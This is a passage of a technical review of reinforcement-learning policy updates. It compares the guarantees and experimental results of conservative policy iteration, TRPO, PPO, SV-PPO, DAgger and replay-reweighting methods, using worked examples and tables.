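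The agent can estimate the surrogate objective from old runs by using importance ratios to reweight the actions. For very small changes in the policy, this objective matches the true return to first order.

Why not simply maximise it? Hessel and colleagues answer this in an appendix to their Muesli paper. The true change in return is the surrogate's gain plus

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)A^\pi(s,a).$$

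Only states where both the visit frequency and the action probabilities change contribute to this extra term, but the term can be negative and outweigh the gain.

A four-state task from the same paper shows the effect. In state 1, "up" earns 1 and leads to state 2, while "down" earns nothing and leads to state 3. In state 2, up earns −1 and down earns 1. In state 3, up earns 1 and down earns −1. The episode ends after the second action. The policy cannot distinguish between the states, so it goes up with the same probability $p$ in each. The old policy has $p = 0.5$ and an expected return of 0.5.

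| New $p$ | Gain according to the surrogate | True change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | +0.125 | +0.0625 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The old policy visits states 2 and 3 equally often, so when averaged over its visits, the loss from going up in state 2 cancels the gain from going up in state 3. But a policy that always goes up reaches state 2 every time. The surrogate is highest at $p = 1$, where the agent loses its entire return.

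The advantages here are exact, so critic error isn't the cause of the problem. A policy that could distinguish the states would go down in state 2, and the update would be safe, as in exact policy iteration. Neural networks can distinguish states, but they use the same weights for all of them, so an update that suits one state can also change the policy in another.

### The TRPO guarantee and the practical algorithm

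Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ the largest size of any advantage. Then

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\ge\; L(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

In the proof, both policies choose actions using shared random numbers, arranged so that they agree as often as possible and disagree with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. As in the proof for mixtures, the surrogate is wrong only if the policies disagree at least twice, so the penalty contains $\alpha^2$.

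The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the largest KL divergence in any state can replace $\alpha^2$ in the penalty. If the agent maximises the surrogate minus this penalty, the best score is at least $V^\pi(s_0)$, which is the old policy's score. The new policy's return is at least its score, so the return cannot fall.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600 even if no advantage exceeds 1, and the resulting steps are tiny. The practical algorithm therefore departs from the theory:

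- It sets a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of subtracting a penalty. In the 2015 robot experiments the limit was 0.01.
- It limits the average KL divergence over the old policy's visits, because limiting it in every state is impractical.
- It uses estimated advantages instead of exact ones.

Schulman and colleagues could compare the average limit with the per-state limit only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task. The stricter, per-state version learned somewhat more slowly but behaved similarly.

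The choice of limit matters more when the critic is wrong about a rare state. In the two-decision example, the critic's estimate for $b$ is 1, and the old policy goes right 1% of the time and plays $b$ 10% of the time. Only about 1% of its visits are to $s_1$, so even a drastic change there barely affects the average. The table shows the best update under each kind of limit, according to the critic's estimates.

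| KL limit of 0.01 applies to | Goes right | Plays $b$ in $s_1$ | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over visits | 1.5% | 74% | +0.0028 | −0.0055 |
| Every state | 3.1% | 15% | +0.0010 | −0.00005 |

### A bound in the average divergence

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the theory closer to the practical algorithm. Let $m$ be the largest size of the new policy's average advantage in any single state, and $D(s)$ the total variation distance between the policies in state $s$. Then

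$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a) \;-\; \frac{2\gamma m}{1-\gamma}\,D(s)\Big].$$

Changing the policy in a rare state now adds to the penalty only in proportion to how often the old policy visits that state, although $m$ is still a maximum over all states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had derived a bound that penalises the average divergence, and used it to limit how much performance a TRPO update can lose.

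With an average KL limit of $\delta$, the update can lower the return by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma m/(1-\gamma)^2$. This holds because the old policy itself satisfies the limit, so the best update within the limit has a surrogate gain of at least zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the loss is at most $1{,}400m$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if $m$ is below about 0.07.

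Achiam and colleagues wanted the bound for tasks in which the agent must also keep harms, such as damage to a robot, under set limits. The same reasoning bounds how far an update can exceed those limits. They also found that the fully guaranteed steps were too small to use, so their algorithm uses a trust region instead.

### How PPO clips its updates

TRPO needs a fairly complicated optimisation at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with ordinary gradient ascent on a modified surrogate. Each round of proximal policy optimization (PPO) has three steps:

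1. Run the old policy for a set number of steps and estimate the advantage $\hat A$ of each action taken.
2. Make several passes over the data, adjusting the new policy to increase the average of $\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,\hat A\big)$, where $\rho$ is the importance ratio of the new policy to the old one.
3. Discard the data and treat the new policy as the old one.

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The objective then takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

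| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Pushes it up |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Pushes it down |

Once a good action has become 20% more likely than under the old policy, making it even more likely does not improve the objective. If an action's probability has moved the wrong way, the objective still pushes it back.

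Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability ratio past the clipping range, but it does not stop the ratio from going further. When a ratio is at 1.5 and the advantage is positive, that sample contributes no gradient, while the other samples keep changing the same network. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proved that the next small step moves a clipped ratio further out whenever the overall gradient points in that direction. In over a million samples, this condition held 25–45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, some ratios exceeded 4.

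Clipping also has no effect at the start of a round, when every ratio is 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first gradient step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective.

Finally, the objective contains ratios only for the actions in the data. Suppose the old policy chooses three actions in a state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data from that state contain only the first action. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of 1 on that sample, but the KL divergence that TRPO limits is infinite.

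Bounded ratios would still be useful if PPO could enforce them. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that they limit total variation, the distance used in the guarantee. If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could not exceed 0.1. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter fix, which starts clipping when the KL divergence becomes too large and then pulls the policy back toward the old one.

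### Distribution shift and critic error

A trust region addresses only one of the two penalties in Corollary 3.6, the one for distribution shift. If two policies differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation in every state, their visitation distributions differ by at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, according to a lemma that Sandhu and Parr take from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Limiting the update does not reduce the critic's error on the training data, an error that TRPO's theory leaves out.

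For the update with the average KL limit in the two-decision example, the critic predicts a gain of 0.0028, but the actual result is a loss of 0.0055. Critic error accounts for 0.0064 of this gap, because the surrogate computed with the true advantages gives a loss of 0.0036. The other 0.0019 comes from visiting $s_1$ more often.

Shrinking the trust region reduces the loss from shift with the square of the step size, but it reduces the effect of critic error and the predicted gain only in proportion to the step size. If the critic is wrong about which actions are better in the states the old policy visits, there may be no step small enough to be safe.

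Conservative policy iteration guards against this by testing each candidate's advantage with real runs before mixing it in. TRPO and PPO have no such test, though the original TRPO estimated action values from the returns of real runs, which are noisy but free of a critic's systematic errors. PPO relies more on its critic. With the settings that Engstrom and colleagues used, its advantage estimates draw mainly on real rewards over roughly the next 17 steps and on the critic's values after that.

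### Update sizes in theory and in practice

Even with exact advantages, Achiam and colleagues' bound can guarantee improvement only for small updates. The new policy's average advantage cannot exceed $m$, so the right-hand side of the bound can be positive only if the average total variation distance is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the KL divergence between successive policies on a simulated humanoid. In well-tuned runs of TRPO and PPO, the average stayed within TRPO's limit of 0.07 for that task, although PPO's largest probability ratios consistently fell outside the clipping range. Sandhu and Parr put the typical average divergence at about 0.05 and say this is at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement.

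The factor of 20 appears to come from dividing a KL divergence by a different kind of quantity, conservative policy iteration's largest mixing weight of 0.0025. Converting both to total variation gives a similar factor. The conversions below assume that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, as is usual for simulated robots, and that the update shifts the mean equally far in every state.

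| Update | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Multiple of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's limit in the 2015 experiments | 0.01 | 0.06 | 11 |
| Typical TRPO and PPO updates | 0.05 | 0.13 | 25 |
| Muesli's largest target change | – | 0.46 | 91 |

Muesli's figure comes from how it builds its target policy. It normalises the estimated advantages, clips them to between −1 and 1, multiplies each old probability by the exponential of the result, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Keeping the figure below 0.005 would require clipping the advantages at about ±0.01. With the ±1 limit, Muesli matched the Atari scores of MuZero, a leading agent that plans ahead.

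### Why the methods often work anyway

One explanation is that the bounds describe the worst case. In the four-state task, raising $p$ from 0.5 to any value below 0.75 increases the return, so a change of 0.2 in total variation is safe.

Limiting the size of a policy update can help even when no guarantee applies. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed KL limit. Both solved the two easier tasks, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forward. The 2017 PPO experiments compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping scored 0.82 and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. With no limit, the score was −0.39, mainly because one robot ended up far worse than random.

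Another explanation is that much of PPO's performance comes from implementation details. Besides clipping updates, PPO's standard code rescales rewards, normalises observations, initialises the networks in a particular way and lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested these details separately from the update rule and averaged each score over at least 80 trained agents.

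| Update rule | PPO's extra details | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the implementation details raised every score, by 132 to 557 points. Switching between PPO and TRPO changed the scores by 47 to 242 points, and neither was consistently better. PPO without clipping scored higher than clipped PPO without the details, and it matched full PPO on the humanoid.

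Different learning rates probably explain the apparent contradiction with the 2017 result. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, and its best learning rates for the policy were five to seven times lower than those of full PPO. These lower rates may have kept the updates small without clipping. The 2017 experiments removed clipping but left the learning rate unchanged. Together, the results suggest that limiting the update matters more than how the algorithm does it.

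The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues provide less evidence about the critic. Rescaling rewards may help by making values easier to learn, but the experiments measured rewards and policy changes, not critic error.

A third explanation is that the agent corrects its mistakes with new data. If an update leads the agent to states it overrates, the next round of data comes from those states, and keeping the update small limits the harm done before those data arrive. The forked experiments on Atari support this explanation, because good agents collapsed once they stopped learning from their own play. But those agents chose actions directly from estimated values, so the result may not fully apply to PPO.

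PPO may collect little new data in the states where its critic is inaccurate. Sandhu and Parr trained PPO in a four-room grid world where 20% of moves go in a random direction. The critic overestimated values in rarely visited areas, and the policy there became worse. Later updates steered the agent away from those areas, leaving little data to correct the critic. Random moves still took the agent there occasionally, and its performance collapsed around the eightieth round.

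Final scores are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes, because a run can end with a high score even after many updates that made the policy worse. A better test would measure the return before and after each update, along with the critic's error on the states the new policy visits, while varying the step size and the implementation details separately.

### Newer kinds of region

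The average KL divergence can stay small while a few importance ratios become very large. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, measure the overlap between the policies instead:

$$\sum_a\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)}.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no actions in common. For small changes, one minus the overlap is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so an overlap of at least 0.9975 corresponds to TRPO's limit of 0.01. The two limits differ for rare actions. If an update raises an action's probability from 0.01% to 1%, a ratio of 100, and scales down the rest evenly, the KL divergence is 0.0095, which is within its limit, but the overlap is 0.9959, which is below the minimum of 0.9975.

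An enforced overlap of 0.9975 guarantees a total variation distance of at most about 0.07, which is far above 0.005. The evidence for higher returns is therefore experimental. In nine runs on a simulated humanoid, the clipped version kept improving after PPO had levelled off. Trivedi and colleagues describe this version as bounding the ratios, but it clips the square root of each ratio inside the same kind of minimum as PPO. Like PPO, it removes the incentive to push ratios past the clipping range but doesn't prevent them from going there.

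Dong and colleagues designed their trust region to account for unreliable critics. Their policies turn random noise into an action over many small steps, and they limit the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of that whole process, which also limits the divergence between the resulting actions. When the divergence over the whole process exceeds a preset threshold, the algorithm gives more weight to staying close to the pretrained policy.

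Because the region stays centred on the pretrained policy, small changes cannot add up to a large drift the way they can in TRPO. But the budget is not based on any measurement of the critic's error, and staying within it does not guarantee a higher return. In tests on 50 simulated tasks with fixed data, the method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the strongest alternative.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits the network's weights instead of its action probabilities. It is designed for an agent that already behaves safely on one task and must learn another. It needs a list of unsafe actions, those with any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. It then calculates a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the agent's most probable action is never on the list. After each PPO update, the method moves any weight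 outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

Anisimov and colleagues avoid the chicken-and-egg problem by checking every state that has an unsafe action, even those the agent is unlikely to visit. This is feasible in the small grid worlds they tested. The guarantee covers only the listed actions on the original task, so a certified update can still lower the return on either task.

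## Collecting data from the next policy before adopting it

Mixing and trust regions keep the new policy near the states in the old data. In Sandhu and Parr's approach, Approximate Next Policy Sampling, the agent instead collects its training data with a policy close to the one it is about to adopt. The tandem experiments on Atari also suggest that such data helps, since passive agents caught up with the active ones once half of their data came from their own play.

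### How SV-API works

Stable Value Approximate Policy Iteration (SV-API) alternates between running a provisional policy and refitting the critic until the critic's estimates stop changing. The target policy $\pi$ stays frozen in the meantime, while a behavioural policy $\beta$ collects the data. The two start out identical, and each round has four steps:

1. Run $\beta$ and record the results.
2. Fit the critic to the values of $\pi$, using these data.
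3. Use the critic to improve $\beta$.
4. If the critic has settled, make the improved $\beta$ the new target policy. Otherwise, keep $\pi$ and start another round.

If the agent adopted $\beta$ in every round, this would be ordinary approximate policy iteration.

The "dynamic" version of step 4 measures how much the critic's estimates change on the current data, relative to the size of the returns. The agent adopts $\beta$ once this change has stayed below a threshold for a minimum number of rounds, or when a time limit is reached. The "static" version has no test and adopts $\beta$ after a fixed number of rounds.

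The algorithm performs at its best in the two-decision example, where the critic wrongly values $b$ at 1. Suppose each round is one episode, $b$ does not come up in round 1, $\beta$ is always greedy after round 1, and the agent waits for two stable rounds in a row.

| Round | Behavioural policy | Expected return | Critic's value for $b$ afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old policy | 0.5004 | 1 | Stable once, so keep the old target |
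| 2 | Right, $b$ | 0 | 0 | Critic changed, so keep the old target |
| 3 | Right, $a$ | 0.60 | 0 | Stable once, so keep the old target |
| 4 | Right, $a$ | 0.60 | 0 | Stable twice, so adopt "right, $a$" |

The trial in round 2 loses about 0.5 in reward, which the better policy recovers in about five episodes. Mixing in the same flawed candidate gained at most 0.0005 per update.

Step 2 requires off-policy evaluation because it estimates the values of $\pi$ from data collected with $\beta$. In round 2 the agent goes right and gets no reward, but going right still has a value of 0.54 under the old policy, which usually plays $a$ afterwards. If the critic used the trial's return without correcting for the difference in policies, its estimate for going right would fall towards 0, and the agent might start going left again.

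Sandhu and Parr built SV-API into PPO to make SV-PPO. PPO's clipping applies to successive behavioural policies, so $\beta$ moves in small steps but can drift far from $\pi$. SV-PPO needs no more runs than PPO, and its main extra computation is finding the frozen policy's action probabilities for the importance ratios. It caps these ratios, at 5 in the Atari experiments, to keep learning stable. The cap biases the critic because, with a cap of 5, an action that $\pi$ takes ten times as often as $\beta$ gets only half the weight it should.

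### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Sandhu and Parr covers a round in which the agent adopts $\beta$. It assumes that the critic's average error on the current behavioural policy's visits is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the improved $\beta$ differs from the current one by at most $\delta(1-\gamma)$ in total variation in every state. As in Corollary 3.6, no single error may exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Then

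$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\varepsilon-\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the estimated expected advantage of the new target policy $\pi'$ over the old one. The proof takes two steps. The new target policy is the improved $\beta$, so its visits differ from the training distribution by at most $\delta$. Corollary 3.6 then gives the result. The old and new target policies can be any distance apart.

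Conservative policy iteration with a mixing weight of $\delta(1-\gamma)$ changes the policy by at most the same amount in every state. If it finds the best candidate, with policy advantage $A$, it guarantees a gain of at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\delta(1-\gamma)A-2\gamma\delta^2\Big).$$

Here the gain shrinks with $\delta$ and the penalty shrinks with $\delta^2$, so if $A$ is positive, a small enough step is safe. In Theorem 4.1, only the penalty shrinks, so as $\delta$ approaches zero, the guarantee approaches $(\mathbb{A}-\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, which is negative if the critic's error exceeds the estimated advantage. The table compares the guaranteed change in return at $\gamma=0.9$, with both advantages set to 0.5.

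| $\delta$ | Conservative policy iteration | Theorem 4.1, $\varepsilon=0$ | Theorem 4.1, $\varepsilon=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.0028 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.01 | +0.0032 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.001 | +0.0005 | +4.8 | −1.2 |

With an accurate critic, SV-API's guaranteed gain is hundreds or thousands of times larger, but no value of $\delta$ makes the update safe if the critic is inaccurate. Conservative policy iteration avoids this problem because it measures $A$ in real runs.

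The condition on $\delta$ is also very strict over long horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$, with a perfect critic and an estimated gain of 10 in return, successive behavioural policies would have to be within 0.000005 of each other in every state. A typical PPO update on simulated robots changes the policy by about 0.13, which is 26,000 times as much. Experiments with SV-PPO therefore test the idea of sampling ahead under conditions that the theorem does not cover.

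### Results in a grid world

In the four-room grid world where PPO's performance collapsed, SV-PPO learned the optimal policy. Its first target policy moved at random, so it rarely got near the goal, where the values are highest. SV-PPO kept this target policy for 30 rounds while $\beta$ learned to reach the goal, and the critic's estimates near the goal became much better. SV-PPO changed the target policy 40 times over 195 rounds.

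Around round 50, some 30 rounds before the collapse, PPO's critic began to overestimate the values of states along the left wall. The agent recovered mainly by avoiding the bottom room. Even at the end of training, it headed for the top route when random moves had left it closer to the bottom one.

SV-PPO's critic overestimated fewer of the same states, and the agent soon explored the room and corrected the error. Sandhu and Parr attribute this partly to the frozen target policy, whose true values were lower because it was weaker than PPO's current policy. With lower estimates, the agent explored the bottom room more consistently instead of heading for the left wall.

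The two methods' training data matched the states the next policy visits about equally well, so better-matched data probably don't explain the difference. The longer evaluation of each target policy is a more likely explanation.

### Results on Atari and simulated robots

Sandhu and Parr then compared SV-PPO with PPO on 16 Atari games (five runs each) and 12 robot tasks in the Brax physics simulator (twelve runs each). Update sizes are given as KL divergences relative to PPO's.

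| | Atari, dynamic | Atari, static | Brax, dynamic | Brax, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, % of PPO | 105.0 | 104.0 | 100.2 | 97.4 |
| Middle half of tasks, % of PPO | 98.2–115.2 | 98.8–139.8 | 98.5–104.2 | 85.7–104.0 |
| Tasks with a higher score than PPO | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Size of target-policy updates | 1.96× | 6.11× | 1.08× | 14.89× |
| Behavioural change at adoption | 0.70× | 0.94× | 1.05× | 1.40× |

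On 16 Atari games, the dynamic version was significantly better than PPO on six and the static version on seven. Neither was significantly worse on any game. At the 10% significance level used, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences, counting both directions, so the improvement is probably real. However, much of it comes from a few games. The static version scored 787% of PPO's result on Asterix and 186% on Phoenix, but its median gain was only 4%.

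The size of the target-policy updates does not seem to explain the gains. The dynamic version gained most on Asterix and Phoenix, where its updates were smaller than PPO's. Its largest updates, 27 times the size of PPO's, were on DoubleDunk, where it scored 99% of PPO's result. The static version's updates were 6.11 times the size of PPO's, but each one replaces nine PPO updates. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so nine PPO updates in unrelated directions would add up to about nine times the divergence of one. By that estimate, the static version changes the policy no faster than PPO does.

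The smaller changes in behaviour at adoption are more encouraging, because the theorem's penalty depends on them. Sandhu and Parr attribute them to the longer evaluation of each policy, arguing that the algorithms differ in no other way. But SV-PPO also corrects for off-policy data. This correction shortens the run of real rewards used in each advantage estimate, which may also help make the changes smaller.

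The Brax results are less informative about the method. The dynamic version updated its target in about 97% of rounds on most tasks, so it was almost the same as plain PPO. The static version, which updated every eighth round, scored 73% as high as PPO on a two-legged walker and 78% as high on a pushing task. Sandhu and Parr suspect the cause is the importance ratios, which vary a great deal when actions are drawn from a normal distribution.

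A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If two such policies have the same spread but differ by a KL divergence of 0.5, reweighted data on single actions are about 37% as informative as data from the target policy. For sequences of ten actions, the figure is below 0.01%. SV-PPO caps the ratios it multiplies along a sequence, which keeps the weights from exploding but gives rewards several steps ahead less influence on the estimates. Sandhu and Parr suggest trying SV-API with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy, which could keep the ratios closer to 1.

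### Stable but wrong

Sandhu and Parr describe the stability test as a proxy for two quantities the agent cannot measure, the critic's error and the shift in its data. In the grid world, the proxy tracked the critic's error on the next policy's states reasonably well. But a critic can be stable because the data don't cover the cases it gets wrong. In the two-decision example, $b$ never comes up in round 1, so the critic does not change. If the agent waits for only one stable round, it then adopts "right, $b$" and its target policy's return falls to zero.

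This is possible because the agent adopts the *improved* $\beta$, which has not yet collected any data. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the improved $\beta$ to be close to the current one, but the algorithm does not check this. Waiting longer and PPO's small steps both help, because $\beta$ then plays $b$ a little more often each round and the critic trains on the results before $\beta$ plays $b$ most of the time.

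More data from the agent's own policy do not always correct a critic either. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (Robohub, 2020) presents work by Kumar, Gupta and Levine on this problem. In a one-step task, an agent that overrates an action takes it, sees the real reward and lowers its estimate. The researchers call this corrective feedback. In longer tasks, most critics bootstrap from their estimates for the next state. If those estimates are wrong, the critic learns the same wrong value however many times the agent repeats the current action.

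Their example is a tree with seven states and two actions in each. The agent's data contain few visits to the states at the ends of the branches, and the approximator ties the values of these states to those of other states. The resulting errors persist and spread back towards the root, even when the critic fits its targets as well as it can. Updating the tree level by level from the ends gives the correct values with the same approximator. In larger experiments, the critic's error sometimes fell quickly at first and then settled well above zero, even without sampling error. Such a critic could pass SV-API's test despite being inaccurate. PPO's estimates use many steps of real rewards, so SV-PPO is probably less exposed to this problem than methods that look one step ahead.

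The time limit can also force an update even when the test fails. On DoubleDunk, the typical change in the critic was 16 times the threshold, and the agent updated its target in 3% of rounds, about the rate that the 33-round limit would produce by itself. Most adoptions on Breakout also came from the time limit. Sandhu and Parr claim only that a forced update is no less safe than one in standard approximate policy iteration.

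Even when the guarantee applies, it only compares one target policy with the next. Between adoptions, $\beta$ acts instead of the target policy and earns the actual rewards. A bad trial in a video game wastes only computing time, but on a physical robot it can cause real losses even though the theorem's guarantee holds.

SV-API's test uses only the critic, but the agent could also use those rewards as a check. It already runs each behavioural policy, so before adopting one, it could compare that policy's average return with the target policy's.

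### Learning from an expert's answers

Imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions instead of estimating values, has a similar problem with an easier solution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. One early mistake can take it to unfamiliar states, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at $\epsilon$ throughout.

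Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the learner on the states that the learner itself visits:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Run the learner's policy and ask the expert what it would have done in each state visited.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

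If a policy has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert recovers quickly, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound $T^2\epsilon$, no better than before.

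The algorithm can find such a policy even though each new policy visits new states. In each round, the algorithm tests the latest policy on the states that policy visits, which were not in its training data. Training on the data from all earlier rounds keeps the average error across these tests close to the error of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and that policy performs well on the states it visits. The guarantee does not cover every policy in the sequence, and performance can fall from one round to the next.

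DAgger can keep all its data because the expert's answer in a state doesn't depend on what the learner does elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterward, so old estimates go out of date when that later behavior changes. SV-API's frozen target keeps the correct values fixed for a while, but the agent has to estimate them from rewards instead of asking an expert.

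### Choosing where runs start

With a simulator, an agent can also start some runs in states that its policy rarely reaches. If half the runs in the two-decision example start in $s_1$, the old policy plays $b$ in about 5% of runs instead of 0.1%. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) adds restarts to PPO, which cannot easily reuse old experience, so that the current policy can act again from selected states and produce fresh data. These states can be chosen uniformly or in a way that favours particular states or episodes.

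Restarts can be slow if the simulator cannot jump directly to a state. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) trains PPO on a card game and returns to earlier situations by replaying all the actions that led there. The replay takes simulator time in addition to the time used for training.

The choice of starting states matters most for algorithms whose guarantees depend on it. Policy search by dynamic programming, the best method in Scherrer's comparison, trains on a fixed distribution of states and learns the last action first, the same order that gave correct values in the seven-state tree. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated bibliography, lists both this method and conservative policy iteration as needing an oracle for the states that an *optimal* policy visits. Knowing those states is harder than knowing the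 next policy's states, but a broad enough distribution can replace the oracle.

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) shows how an agent can build such a distribution when every run has to begin in the same state. The agent keeps the policies it has learned so far, called a policy cover. To start from varied states, it follows one of these policies for a while and then switches to the policy it is training. Bonus rewards encourage the new policy to visit poorly covered states, and the agent then adds that policy to the cover. The agent can still use its older policies to return to states that the newest one avoids.

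The number of samples this method needs grows only polynomially with the horizon in tasks where a table or a suitable linear formula can represent the values. Standard policy-gradient methods can need exponentially many, as on the 50-state chain. When the method groups similar states, the grouping needs to be accurate only on the states a good policy visits. But the bound multiplies the average grouping error on those states by $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$.

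Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, use one policy to earn reward and another to explore. Within each episode, only one policy acts, and each policy has its own store of data. The reward-seeking policy, Jekyll, learns from a mixture of both stores, so it keeps improving in states it no longer visits.

In theory, an update based on exact values never lowers the return, whichever states it covers, but the policy reaches the optimum only if the total weight of updates in every state grows without limit. In tests with exact values, updating the states that the current policy visits failed on a 15-state chain that offered a small immediate reward for stopping. Spreading half the updates evenly over all states solved a 25-state chain where the reward for stopping was much more tempting.

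When the agent had to learn the values, Jekyll alone did slightly better than standard updates on randomly generated tasks. Jekyll and Hyde together scored lower under one exploration schedule, because Hyde, the exploring policy, controlled some of the episodes. As with SV-API, some of the rewards come from a policy other than the one the theory describes.

### Reweighting stored data

*Foresight Distribution Adjustment for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reweights the data in a replay buffer to resemble the next policy's visits. The researchers first tested whether training the critic on the next policy's actual visits would help, using a maze small enough to simulate that policy beforehand. Learning was fastest with the next policy's visits, slower with the current policy's and slowest with the whole buffer. This is more direct evidence for next-policy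 sampling than the SV-PPO experiments, because only the training distribution changed, but it comes from one small maze.

Outside such a maze, their method predicts the next policy's visits. If an update makes an action more likely, the states that follow it also become more likely. For a small update, the method multiplies the weight of a visit at time $t$ by

$$1+\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t}A(s_i,a_i),$$

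where the sum covers the advantages of the actions so far and $\eta$ reflects the size of the update. In the maze, the prediction was 75% closer to the next policy's true visits than the current policy's visits were early in training, and 49% closer later on. Combined with SAC, the method learned faster or scored higher than SAC on many simulated robot tasks.

In practice, the method replaces the sum with the rewards so far plus the estimated value of the latest state, minus that of the starting state. This shortcut relies on the same cancellation as the performance difference lemma, and it can have the wrong sign when the critic guiding the policy is wrong. Suppose the buffer in the two-decision example contains an episode of going right and playing $b$. By the critic's estimates, the two advantages add up to about $+0.40$, which correctly indicates that the next policy will repeat these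 actions. The shortcut gives $0-0.50=-0.50$ because the episode earned nothing, so it would reduce the weight of data that could correct the critic.

DisCor, the method that Kumar, Gupta and Levine developed, instead reduces the weight of data whose training targets are probably wrong. It keeps a running estimate $\Delta$ of the error that has built up in the critic, adding the latest one-step error to the discounted error expected in the next state. Each transition then gets a weight proportional to

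$$\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]/\tau\big),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=1$, an expected error of 0.1 in the next state gives a weight of 0.91, and an error of 2 gives 0.14. According to Robohub, adding DisCor to SAC raised the success rate by about 50% on average over six robot-arm tasks.

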